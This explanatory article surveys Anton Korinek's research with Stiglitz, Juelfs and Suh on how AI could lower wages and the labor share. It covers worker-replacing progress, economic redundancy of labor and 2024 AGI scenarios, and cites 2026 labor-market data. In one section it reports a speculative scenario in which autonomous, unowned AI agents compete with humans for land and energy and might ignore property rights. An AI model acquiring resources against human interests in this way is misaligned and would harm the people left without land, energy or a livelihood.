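# Anton Korinek's early work on AI, income distribution and the end of work

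## What did Korinek and his co-authors ask about AI and work?

Anton Korinek is an economist who studies how artificial intelligence may affect wages, jobs and the distribution of income. Most working-age people live on their earnings, so a technology that made human work much less valuable would change how they live as well as how firms produce. Korinek took up this problem well before chatbots made it a common topic. He wrote an early paper on it with Joseph Stiglitz in 2017 and another with Megan Juelfs in 2022. Both consider a possible future in which machines can do much or all of the work that people now do for pay.

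### The authors and the two papers

Korinek studied financial crises early in his career and turned to AI in 2015, according to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. He is a professor at the University of Virginia and, as of 2026, heads research on transformative AI at the AI company Anthropic. Stiglitz, of Columbia University, shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets in which some people know more than others. Juelfs worked at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, where she helped run a research institute on business and society.

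Korinek and Stiglitz wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) for other economists. They presented it at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, which circulated it as a working paper in December 2017. A policy audience heard it in February 2018 at a conference of the Technology Policy Institute, which posted a summary under the same title. The University of Chicago Press then published it as chapter 14 of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. Korinek's later papers and the Darden School of Business's *AI and Economic Progress* date the book to 2019, while the NBER's page for the chapter gives 2018.

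Korinek and Stiglitz expected the main economic challenge of AI to be the distribution of income. They asked under what conditions, and with what policies, the gains would reach the workers whom machines replace. Economists like to point out that technical progress can make everybody better off, but Korinek and Stiglitz thought this "too easy a goal" because someone also has to work out how to make it happen.

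The second paper began as a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, so it was first meant for readers concerned with policy and institutions. The NBER version came out in June 2022 (Pethokoukis, 2022, *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*). The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published an expanded version that August as *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022). In October, Korinek and Juelfs discussed it at an event hosted by GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

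Korinek and Juelfs asked who should work, and how everyone should get an income, if machines substitute for people and drive wages down. They answered from the standpoint of an imagined planner who wants the greatest total well-being and can design institutions from scratch. This question is broader than how to compensate people who lose out to a new machine, because the answer could be that many people should stop working altogether. The analysis is conditional on machines replacing labor in this way. In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs thought AI was "clearly nowhere near" being able to do all human work, and Korinek told Pethokoukis that it was prudent to prepare for that possibility in the second half of the century.

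### Wages, factors and gains for everyone

Both papers rely on a few textbook ideas, which a bakery can illustrate. Suppose the first baker adds $400 a day to what the bakery earns after paying for flour and power. A second baker adds $300, and a third, who has to wait for the oven, adds $180. If the going wage is $200 a day, the owner hires only two bakers.

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of work the *marginal product of labor*. Where many employers compete for similar workers, the wage settles at this level, because an employer who pays less loses staff to rivals and one who pays more loses money on the last worker hired. Korinek and Stiglitz write this condition as w = F_L, where w is the wage and F_L is the marginal product of labor. A new technology can therefore raise total output and still lower the wage, if it lowers what one more worker adds.

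The *labor share* is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. With two bakers, the bakery earns $700 a day after materials and pays $400 in wages, so its labor share is about 57 percent.

Economists call inputs to production, such as labor, ovens and land, *factors*. Ovens are a *reproducible* factor because manufacturers can build as many as bakeries will pay for. Robots are reproducible too. The corner site by the railway station is a *fixed* factor because nobody can make a second one, so its rent goes up when more bakeries want it. In the 2017 model of machines that substitute for workers, the results depend heavily on whether some necessary factor is fixed.

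A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. If a new oven earns the owner an extra $300 a day but cuts a baker's pay by $100, it is a Pareto improvement only if the owner gives the baker at least $100 of the gain. Korinek and Stiglitz stressed that even when the gains are large enough to compensate the losers, whether the losers are actually paid depends on taxes, laws and other institutions. They wrote that workers who lose and get nothing act rationally when they resist the machine, as the Luddites did in the English textile trade.

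Compensation may also be impossible. If taxing the owner discourages so much production that the whole $300 is gone before the baker has received $100, no transfer can make them both better off. Korinek and Stiglitz did not rule this out for AI, but they thought it unlikely because a society can change its patent rules, competition policy and public services as well as its taxes.

They also described a worse case, in which a technological advance leaves nearly everyone worse off because markets work badly. Their example is American farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove down crop prices and farm incomes, and farmers whose land had lost its value could not borrow to move to the cities. They also stopped buying city-made goods, so urban workers suffered too. Korinek and Stiglitz offered this as one interpretation of the Depression and did not claim that AI would follow the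 same course.

A strict Pareto test is almost impossible to meet, since nearly every innovation harms some competitor. Korinek and his co-author therefore applied the test to broad groups such as workers and entrepreneurs. That is a reasonable choice for studying politics or the whole economy, but it means that workers can gain as a group in their analysis even when some individual workers do not.

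### Three kinds of technical progress

Korinek and Juelfs distinguished three ways workers' pay can change as output grows. The invented figures below illustrate them for an economy with an initial output of 100, of which workers receive 60. Output then grows to 150 while the number of workers stays the same.

| Kind of progress | Output | Workers' pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 60% |
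| Neutral: pay grows in step with output | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Biased against labor: pay grows more slowly than output | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Labor-saving: pay falls while output rises | 150 | 54 | 36% |

Progress was roughly neutral in industrial countries for most of the time since the Industrial Revolution. In 1939, John Maynard Keynes called the stability of the labor share "a bit of a miracle" (quoted in Money and Banking, *Labor's Declining Share*). Korinek and Juelfs thought that most countries had moved to biased progress in recent decades. In *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024), Karabarbounis found that the labor share had continued to fall in the United States and elsewhere.

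Both papers follow the economist John Hicks in defining *labor-saving progress* as technical change that lowers the demand for labor at given wages and prices. Employers want fewer hours of work at the old wage. If as many people still want jobs, the wage has to fall until employers will hire them all.

The labor share can fall while wages rise. In the table's biased case, the share drops by ten points, but output rises by half, so workers earn a quarter more than before. Total pay is the labor share multiplied by output, so with output at 150, it falls below its starting level of 60 only if the share falls below 40 percent. This happens in the labor-saving case, where the share is 36 percent and total pay is 54.

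Recent American figures fit the biased case. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charted a decline in labor's share of nonfarm business income from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a further fall the next quarter in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Yet hourly wages had risen by 3 percent after inflation since the end of 2019, while profits had risen by 50 percent, according to figures from the journalist Greg Ip quoted in econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

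The same arithmetic applies to much larger changes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled an extreme scenario in which AI raises US output in 2030 to 32 percent above what it would otherwise be, while the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, highlighted their result that total labor income barely changes, because 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60.

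In that scenario, however, wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs end up 34 percent higher. Pay can thus fall for some workers even when it does not fall for labor as a whole. Korinek and Juelfs thought this had already happened to less-educated Americans, whose real wages stagnated or fell over several decades, in large part because of automation. They suggested that highly skilled workers might be next.

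### Why 250 years of rising wages did not reassure them

Labor-saving progress across a whole economy would depart from the historical pattern. Machines took over much heavy physical work in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and computers later took over routine data processing. Each time, people moved into other work and average wages rose. Korinek and Juelfs reported this evidence fairly, including an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that 63.5 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

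Korinek and Stiglitz described two views of AI's place in the history of automation. Some economists, including Robert Gordon, see it as the latest wave. Others see it as the culmination, because a machine with general intelligence could replace people in every kind of work. Korinek and Stiglitz did not choose between these views for the long run. They judged that AI was more likely to substitute for workers than to assist them, but did not derive this from their models.

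The disagreement is about why wages rose. Earlier machines always left large areas of work that only people could do, and the growing economy needed more of that work. Korinek and Juelfs discussed a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks in every period, yet wages rise forever because people stay essential for the tasks that are left. If machines could do those too, the model would no longer apply, and there would be no historical precedent for what happens next.

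Korinek and Juelfs concluded that no physical or economic law guarantees that the pattern will continue. They added that the pattern is fairly recent, since living standards had hardly moved for most of humanity before the Industrial Revolution. Ben Charoenwong of the National University of Singapore, who commented on the paper at a 2023 webinar, summarized their question as "What if no?" in the discussion slides.

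This seems right, but the stagnation before 1750 shows only that long trends can end. That removes a reason for confidence without giving a reason to expect a break. Any such reason has to come from what machines turn out to be able to do and at what cost.

Economic statistics did not settle the question in 2017, when productivity was growing slowly despite the excitement about AI. Korinek and Stiglitz recalled that computers spread in the 1980s but showed up in productivity figures only in the 1990s. The statistics were still inconclusive in 2026, when Korinek told Cole that "you can't really see AI anywhere yet" in the large economic aggregates. Korinek and colleagues acknowledged that the muted effects on the labor market could mean that AI's impact will stay modest, or that a much larger change has just begun.

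### Low pay, with no fixed number of jobs

People who worry that machines will replace workers are often told they have fallen for the *lump-of-labor fallacy*, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so every job a machine takes is gone for good. If supermarkets installed self-checkout tills and dismissed their cashiers, someone who believed this would expect the number of jobs in the country to fall permanently by the number of cashiers dismissed.

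Korinek and his two co-authors called the belief false. The cashiers compete for other work, which pushes wages down a little and makes it profitable for employers to create new jobs. Progress also brings extra income, which people spend on things that other people make. Wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going rate can find one.

That reply leaves out how much the jobs will pay. The number of jobs recovers because pay falls, and Korinek and Juelfs were worried about how far it might fall. Suppose that a person needs $30 a day to survive and that, with capable machines everywhere, one more worker adds only $20 a day to output. Employers would still offer jobs at $20 a day, but nobody could live on that. Korinek and Juelfs use the term *economic redundancy of labor* for this condition, in which a person's work is worth less than their *subsistence cost*, the cost of what they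 need to survive. Korinek told Pethokoukis that once AI can do everything, "humans can still work", though perhaps for too little to make a living.

Korinek and Stiglitz attributed unemployment to wages that fail to adjust and workers who fail to adjust. Employers may keep pay above the level at which everyone would find work, because staff who feel underpaid put in less effort. Jobs may also disappear faster than people can retrain or move. Neither explanation assumes a limit on the number of jobs. In their most extreme case, low pay itself causes unemployment. When a worker's marginal product falls below the cost of living and the state provides no support, an employer gains nothing by offering the market wage, because people who cannot feed themselves on it cannot keep working.

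## How can wages fall while output rises?

The wage depends on how much one more worker adds to output. Wages can therefore fall, even in a growing economy, when labor becomes plentiful relative to the other things production needs. Korinek and Stiglitz studied the most extreme case, in which a machine can fully replace a human worker. They called it *worker-replacing progress* and modelled it with a single equation.

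### Adding machine workers to the economy

Y = F(K, H + M)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment, H is human labor, and M is *machine labor*, the work of machines that are perfect substitutes for people. The plus sign expresses the main assumption, that an employer who needs ten units of labor does not care how many come from people. The function F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and total labor doubles output.

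When somebody adds one unit of machine labor, output rises by that unit's marginal product, and under competition the machine's owner receives all of it. Labor is now more plentiful relative to capital, so existing workers earn a little less and existing capital earns a little more. Since the extra output all goes to the machine's owner, capital's gain must come from the pay of existing labor.

Korinek and Stiglitz proved this with Euler's theorem, which implies that under constant returns the payments to labor and capital add up to output:

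(H + M)·F_L + K·F_K = F(K, H + M)

F_L is the wage and F_K is the return on a unit of capital. When M rises by one small unit, the right side rises by F_L. The left side also rises by F_L, the new machine's own earnings, plus two further terms. Those two must therefore sum to zero:

(H + M)·F_LL + K·F_KL = 0

F_LL is the change in the wage, which is negative, and F_KL is the change in the return on capital. Capital gains what existing labor loses. When the first machine is added (M = 0), people bear the whole loss. As more machines are added, machine owners bear part of it, because each new machine also lowers the value of the older machines' work.

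In a numerical example, output is Y = √(K × (H + M)), a standard form in which capital and labor each receive half of output. The economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 workers. Adding one machine raises output by about 0.50, which goes to the machine's owner, while the workers together lose about 0.25 and the owners of capital gain about 0.25. The table shows the results with 300 machines, both with the old capital stock and after capital has caught up.

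| Stage | Output | Wage | Workers' pay | Machine owners' income | Capital owners' income | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workers, 100 units of capital | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 300 machines join them | 200 | 0.25 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Capital grows to 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 12.5% |

In the second row, output has doubled and the wage has halved. Capital owners gain 50 without doing anything, a windfall that Korinek and Stiglitz thought a government could tax. Half of it comes from workers and half from the machines' falling earnings.

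In the third row the wage is back where it started, because each unit of labor again has one unit of capital to work with. But the workers' share of output has not recovered, because they supply only a quarter of the labor and labor as a whole receives half of output, which leaves them an eighth. Korinek and Stiglitz thought such an outcome "would not be too bad for workers" if workers care only about their own income and not about how it compares with other people's. That is a strong assumption, and their own account of unemployment relies on workers who do make such comparisons.

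### The long run and the return of scarcity

An economy reaches the third row only if capital can grow as fast as the number of machines. Korinek and Stiglitz described how this could happen once machines are cheap enough to replace people fully, a threshold they called a singularity point. Labor then stops being the main limit on output. Investors divide their money between robots and ordinary equipment until both earn the same return, which keeps capital in proportion to total labor and holds the wage steady. Output can then grow exponentially without further inventions because people keep building more of both, and the human share of income falls toward zero.

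Korinek and Stiglitz cited work by Andrew Berg and colleagues suggesting that capital may need decades to adjust after a major labor-saving technology. During that time, workers' situation would be close to the one in the second row. Wages could also rise for a while if firms build up capital before the machines arrive, but only if buildings and equipment made for human workers are just as useful to robots.

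The result changes if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose that output is the cube root of capital × total labor × land, with 100 units of each at the start. Output is 100 and the wage is 0.33. If capital and total labor both grow eightfold while land stays at 100, output rises only to 400, the wage falls to 0.17, and the rent on land quadruples. In the example without land, the same eightfold growth would have left the wage unchanged. Korinek and Stiglitz called this the return of scarcity, in which machines end the shortage of labor and the gains go to the owners of whatever remains scarce.

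Rising land prices can also hurt workers as consumers. Even if wages hold up, rich landowners and investors may bid up the best sites in a city, so that workers move to the edge and spend more of the day commuting.

Inventors' incentives work against these declines. As labor's share of income shrinks, inventors gain less by replacing workers and more by saving on whatever has become expensive. If that is land, research should shift toward getting more out of each acre, and enough progress of this kind would support wages much as extra land would. Korinek and Stiglitz did not count on this shift to prevent full replacement, since labor's share might still be large enough near the threshold to make replacing workers profitable. How far wages fall in the long run therefore depends on how easily producers can economize on land, energy and minerals, which the model does not determine.

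### AI agents that compete for land and energy

So far every machine has had a human owner. Korinek and Stiglitz ended with a scenario, presented as speculative, in which people "do not or cannot assert ownership rights" over very intelligent machines. The 150 units of machine income in the third row would then go to the machines, which could spend it on making more machines.

They described a race like the one Thomas Malthus studied in 1798, when he argued that population grows until food runs short. Humans and AI agents both need resources to survive and multiply. AI agents would get steadily better at producing goods and cheaper to make as the price of computing fell, while humans would need about as much food and space as before.

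People would notice little at first. AI agents would mostly want materials such as silicon, which few people need for themselves, and humans would benefit from trading with such productive partners. As the agents multiplied, they would bid up the prices of land and energy until many people could no longer afford enough of either. The human population could shrink without anyone starving, if enough couples decided they could not give children the space and education they wanted.

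Humans would start out owning most of these resources, so the rising prices would at first make them richer. The danger is that they would sell the resources. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested either forbidding such sales, which would create what they called a human "reservation", or paying people an income that rises with resource prices. They acknowledged in a footnote that both remedies require the AI agents to respect property rights. In another footnote, they noted that humanity uses only about 0.1 percent of the energy that reaches Earth from the sun, which weakens the premise of scarcity, at least for energy.

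### Two routes to unemployment

In the model, everyone who wants a job has one, because the wage falls until employers want all the labor on offer. Korinek and Stiglitz named two things that interrupt this process and cause unemployment: wages that do not adjust and workers who cannot adjust fast enough.

Workers may regard a pay cut as unfair if the owner's income is rising, so employers have a reason to keep wages above the *market-clearing* level, at which everyone who wants work finds it. The effect on jobs can be severe when machines are close substitutes for workers. In the second row of the table, the wage has to fall to 0.25 for all 100 people to stay employed. If every employer kept paying the old wage of 0.50, none would hire a person, because the 300 machines would cost only about 0.29 each. Minimum wages could in theory have a similar effect, although Korinek and Stiglitz noted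 that modest increases in the United States had eliminated hardly any jobs.

Finding new work also takes time. Some jobs end every month even in a healthy economy, and faster technical progress ends more of them, so more people are searching at any moment. The search takes longer if they have to retrain or cannot borrow to pay for retraining. Korinek and Stiglitz thought markets handle such upheavals badly on their own. In their account of the Great Depression, recovery came when the government, through its spending in the Second World War, moved farm workers to the cities and taught them factory skills.

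The two problems can reinforce each other. If workers judge a fair wage by what they earned last year, pay falls slowly after a new technology arrives, and unemployment may last long after the original jobs have gone.

### When work earns less than it costs to live

Korinek and Juelfs returned to the extreme case in 2022 and separated what machines can do from what it costs to use them. They wrote output as F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is human labor and m is all other inputs, which makes m broader than the M used in 2017. They defined three conditions.

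*Perfect substitutability* means that enough extra machines could replace any amount of human labor without a loss of output: F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m). Cost does not matter, so a robot nurse that cost $50 million a year would count if it could do the whole job.

*Strong redundancy* also requires that the machines replacing workers in every task cost less than those workers need to survive. Formally, Δm < c₀ℓ, where c₀ is one worker's subsistence cost and each unit of m costs one.

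*Weak redundancy* requires only that the market wage falls below subsistence, F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀. Strong redundancy implies it, because no employer would pay a person more than the price of an equally good machine. Weak redundancy can also arise when machines cannot do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagined an economy that needs one worker to press the machines' on-switch every morning. That worker is essential, but a second would add almost nothing, so the wage collapses if many people compete for the job. Weak redundancy seems the more worrying condition, because a few tasks that only people can do would not be enough to rule it out.

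Weak redundancy also depends on how many people look for work. If more generous benefits lead some people to stop looking, the marginal product of those who remain rises, possibly enough to pay a living wage. Better machines may also make food and housing cheaper, in which case labor becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of living.

Some economists reply that even a country that is worse at producing everything can gain from trade by specializing in what it does least badly. Korinek and Juelfs accepted the principle but pointed out that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and leaves out whether they earn enough to live on. They quoted Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared the future of workers with that of farm horses, which could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived but whose work no longer paid for their feed.

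Another objection is that no one would buy the machines' output if people had no wages. Korinek and Juelfs answered that people can spend income from property or benefits, and that firms can buy output for investment, for example when one machine makes parts for another.

They also estimated how quickly strong redundancy could follow once machines can do everything. If the machines that replace one unit of labor in its most expensive use cost c_m, and this cost halves every two years, the wait is 2 × log₂(c_m/c₀) years, where c₀ is the level the cost must fall to. A fall from $1 billion to $1,000, a factor of a million, takes about 20 halvings, or about 40 years.

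The estimate counts from the point when machines can already do all human work at some price. It also assumes that the whole cost of replacement, including robot bodies, raw materials and electricity, falls at a pace that engineers achieved for computer chips. If the cost halved every four years instead, the wait would double to 80 years. But wages would come under pressure well before the end of the wait. If both figures are costs per year, the machines would undercut a worker who earns $60,000 after about 28 years.

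### What the labor market showed in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month and ranked their occupations by how many tasks a language model could help with or take over. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in their sample rose about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to language models.

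Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

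Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not claim that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed occupations. The gap shrinks by half when they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. But education may be part of how AI affects work, since models are good at what textbooks teach. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic and had begun to fall back before ChatGPT appeared. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

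French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, which the Banque de France published in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ clearly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. By contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence linking AI to the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

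These studies can test the claim that a new technology may reduce demand for particular groups of workers. The American and French results are consistent with that claim but don't establish it, and the Canadian result does not support it. In the competitive model, the wage falls and everyone keeps working, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people in exposed jobs fell in relative terms while their relative base pay hardly changed. Wages that adjust slowly would explain this, as in the 2017 account of unemployment. Alternatively, AI may be taking over both expert and routine tasks, with opposite effects on pay that roughly cancel. Some of the adjustment may also be in bonuses and shares, which the data exclude. Young people who would have worked in exposed occupations are not necessarily unemployed, since growth in other occupations left total employment of 22-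 to 25-year-olds only about 2 percent lower.

This evidence cannot test the bolder claims. AI in 2026 did not replace people in all work, so stable total employment does not refute a model in which machines do replace them, and a shortage of entry-level jobs does not confirm it. Even the overall effect of present-day AI is unsettled. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, attributes this to how little time has passed and to modest adoption by firms.

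In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected higher productivity and moderately lower employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, cheaper goods will do little to offset any loss of pay in those years.

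## Which human work could keep its pay, and how did that question lead to the 2024 scenarios?

Whether wages stay above the cost of living depends on how much work employers still prefer to give to people rather than machines. Korinek and Juelfs answered three arguments that there will always be enough such work: that people are innately better at some tasks, that comparative advantage guarantees them work, and that customers will want a human priest or judge no matter what machines can do.

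### Human superiority and current AI

Korinek and Juelfs accepted that humans might be innately better than machines at something, but they knew of no physical or economic law that guaranteed it. Human intelligence is limited by brain size and had been improving much more slowly than machine intelligence. A machine can take over a job without consciousness or a soul if it can do the tasks that someone pays for, although some of those tasks require a good grasp of people's feelings and intentions.

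Full replacement is therefore possible, but not necessarily near. In 2022 the fastest known supercomputer, which cost more than $1 billion, already had a thousand times the computing power of one estimate for the brain, but Korinek and Juelfs thought that software lagged behind. They wrote that people were still needed for simple but non-routine manual work, and for thinking that involves planning, social intelligence and an understanding of the world.

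The cognitive part of that list is out of date, because AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks on their own. Korinek and colleagues reported in 2026 that users delegate the whole task in about half of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and in about three quarters of its use through other software. By their conservative count, AI use reached about 22 percent of the work in management, professional, sales and office jobs, and 1 percent in all other jobs.

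### What comparative advantage guarantees

The argument from comparative advantage is harder to dismiss, because the theory behind it is correct. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in a day, while a person can write 10 reports or cook 10 meals. The machine is better at both. But it gives up two reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one, so people should do the cooking.

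Even if the theory holds, the cook may not earn enough to live on. The machine could cook the same 10 meals in a fifth of a day. If it costs $50 a day to run, nobody will pay the cook more than $10 for them, which is too little for a person who needs $30 a day to survive.

Korinek and Juelfs replied that trade theory does not address whether people's work covers their upkeep. A producer who can choose between people and machines has to consider this. Once machines cost less than a worker's subsistence, labor is what economists call a dominated technology, meaning it costs more than an alternative that does the same job.

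This reply holds only if machine time is cheap. If a day of machine time were worth $500 because the machine had so much else to do, the cook could earn up to $100. Comparative advantage can support wages as long as machine time stays scarce, but Korinek and Juelfs expected machine time to keep getting cheaper.

### Jobs that people want people to do

Nostalgic jobs would survive even if machines could do them better and more cheaply, because customers want a human to do them. Korinek and Juelfs thought such jobs could be important for keeping wages above subsistence, but only under certain conditions.

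Customers must be able to tell human workers from machines. A robot priest with a superior understanding of the human mind could pass for a person, perhaps by showing a few deliberate flaws. A law requiring machines to identify themselves would solve much of this problem, so this condition looks the easiest to meet.

People must also still prefer the human when the machine does the job better. Korinek and Juelfs expected that AI judges might be more accurate and less biased than human ones, and that self-driving cars might kill far fewer people than human drivers. They thought it could seem "brutish" to insist on the human in such cases. The preference will probably last longer for work like a barista's, where a mistake does little harm, than for a judge's, where an error may send a defendant to prison for years.

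Finally, people need enough income from work or property to pay for services performed by humans. If most income went to machines that no human owned, as in the 2017 scenario of autonomous AI agents, few people could afford those services.

Even if all this holds, there must also be enough nostalgic jobs. Suppose output is $100,000 a year per worker, people spend 5 percent of it on services they want from humans, and machines do everything else. Average pay is then $5,000 a year, less than half of the roughly $11,000 needed to live on $30 a day. If output per worker rose to $400,000 and the share stayed at 5 percent, average pay would be $20,000. A small taste for human service could therefore support everyone in a rich enough economy, if that taste does not fade. Korinek and Juelfs did not estimate the share. Doing so would require data on what people pay for human service when an equally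 good machine is available.

*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) sorted the possible sources of demand for human work by how long they might last. Korinek expected trust in human workers and laws that protect them to help only for a time. The niches he listed as lasting were work that needs authentic human connection, sports and the arts, religious roles, and the oversight of AI. That list does not name judges or lawmakers, two of the three examples from 2022.

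### From jobs to tasks

The 2022 paper dealt mostly with the end point and little with the path to it. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund, began to address that path by contrasting two views of the human brain. In one view, the complexity of what people can do has no upper limit, so automation keeps moving workers into harder tasks, while in the other there is a limit that machines may soon reach.

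In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) built a model around this contrast. They defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divided work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. New jobs only recombine such tasks. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, defines a goal, drafts a text, reads the result and decides whether to try again, and people did all of those things before the job existed. A machine that can do these tasks can do the new job too, which weakens the reassurance that technology always creates new jobs.

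In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in complexity, which they preferred to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. The highest complexity that machines can handle, I, rises exponentially over time. Below that level, capital and labor are interchangeable, so a task's output is k + ℓ, the sum of the capital and labor used on it. Only labor can do tasks above that level. The tasks complement each other, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

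In the numerical version, the economy starts with 4.6 units of capital and one unit of labor, and machines can do 60.8 percent of tasks. Each of those tasks gets about 7.6 units of capital, while each remaining task gets about 2.6 units of labor. Because labor is scarcer per task than capital, a unit of labor earns 1.40 and a unit of capital earns 0.16.

Further automation spreads capital over more tasks and crowds workers into fewer. Labor loses its premium once the automated share of tasks reaches (K/L)/(1 + K/L), because every task then gets the same amount of input. With 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor (K/L = 4.6), that share is 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas and starting values to different levels of automation, with the capital stock held fixed.

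| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 91% |
| 61% (starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 82% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 100% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

Automation raises the wage at first by making the economy more productive, but it also takes tasks away from workers, and this loss eventually outweighs the productivity gain. The wage starts very close to its peak, so it can rise further only if capital grows. Once 82 percent of tasks are automated, the wage has fallen by almost two thirds, even though machines still can't do the other 18 percent. This is close to weak redundancy, where a few tasks that only people can do are not enough to keep wages from falling.

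### The race with capital accumulation

More capital makes labor scarce again. With 10 units of capital per unit of labor, the premium would last until machines could do 91 percent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on what Korinek and Suh called a race between automation and capital accumulation.

If task complexity has no upper limit, wages can keep growing forever. With the parameters used in the simulations, they do so as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 percent a year. Up to 9 percent, faster automation makes wages grow faster, because the economy has plenty of capital to put to new uses. Above 18 percent, the wage falls to the return on capital and stays there. If complexity has a limit, wages collapse no matter how much people save.

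The paper's abstract exists in two wordings. In one, wages may rise forever if the distribution of tasks has a "sufficiently thick infinite tail", meaning enough very complex tasks remain. In the NBER abstract, Korinek and Suh wrote instead that automation must proceed "sufficiently slowly", and Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) was already quoting that wording in March 2024. The result is the same because it depends on how fast the remaining share of tasks shrinks, and either a thicker tail or slower technical progress slows this. Korinek's faculty page, Darden School of Business' *Anton Korinek*, lists the March 2024 paper and no later revision.

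### Four simulations

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise almost in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

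Output grows by about 2 percent a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18 percent a year in the two AGI scenarios. In the fourth scenario, workers lose their premium because automation advances faster than capital accumulates. They regain it once enough capital has built up, because people are still needed for the most complex tasks.

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The figures of 20 and 5 years come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, and the 18 percent follows from the values chosen for productivity, depreciation and people's willingness to save. In his 2024 lecture, Korinek gave a probability of more than 10 percent each to business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within 3 to 5 years, but those probabilities were his own judgement, not a result of the model.

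In this model's "collapse," the wage falls to 0.50, not to zero. The model has no subsistence cost, so we can't use it to determine whether people could live on that wage. A single household owns all the labor and capital, so its total income rises while wages fall. In an extension where workers differ in skill, machines catch up with the least skilled first, and a shrinking group of the most skilled may earn ever more while everyone else's pay falls to the return on capital.

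### What the 2024 model took from the earlier papers

Nostalgic jobs return in the 2024 scenarios as a second limit on automation, set by what society allows rather than by what machines can do. They are also one possible reason for the long tail in the fourth scenario, which Korinek and Suh attributed to legal or cultural barriers. Treating these jobs as a limit makes it possible to estimate how much output would be lost by protecting human work. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start to hold back automation in year 14, and wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually reach almost everything the economy could have produced with full automation. The calculation assumes that society sticks to its choice, but the 2022 conditions give reason to doubt that it would.

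The 2024 scenarios also included the return of scarcity from the 2017 work, with harsher results. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed factor, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peaked after about 10 years. Labor lost its premium after 25 years, even though some tasks always remained for people. The fixed factor lowers the return on further investment as capital accumulates, so capital stops growing fast enough to keep up with automation.

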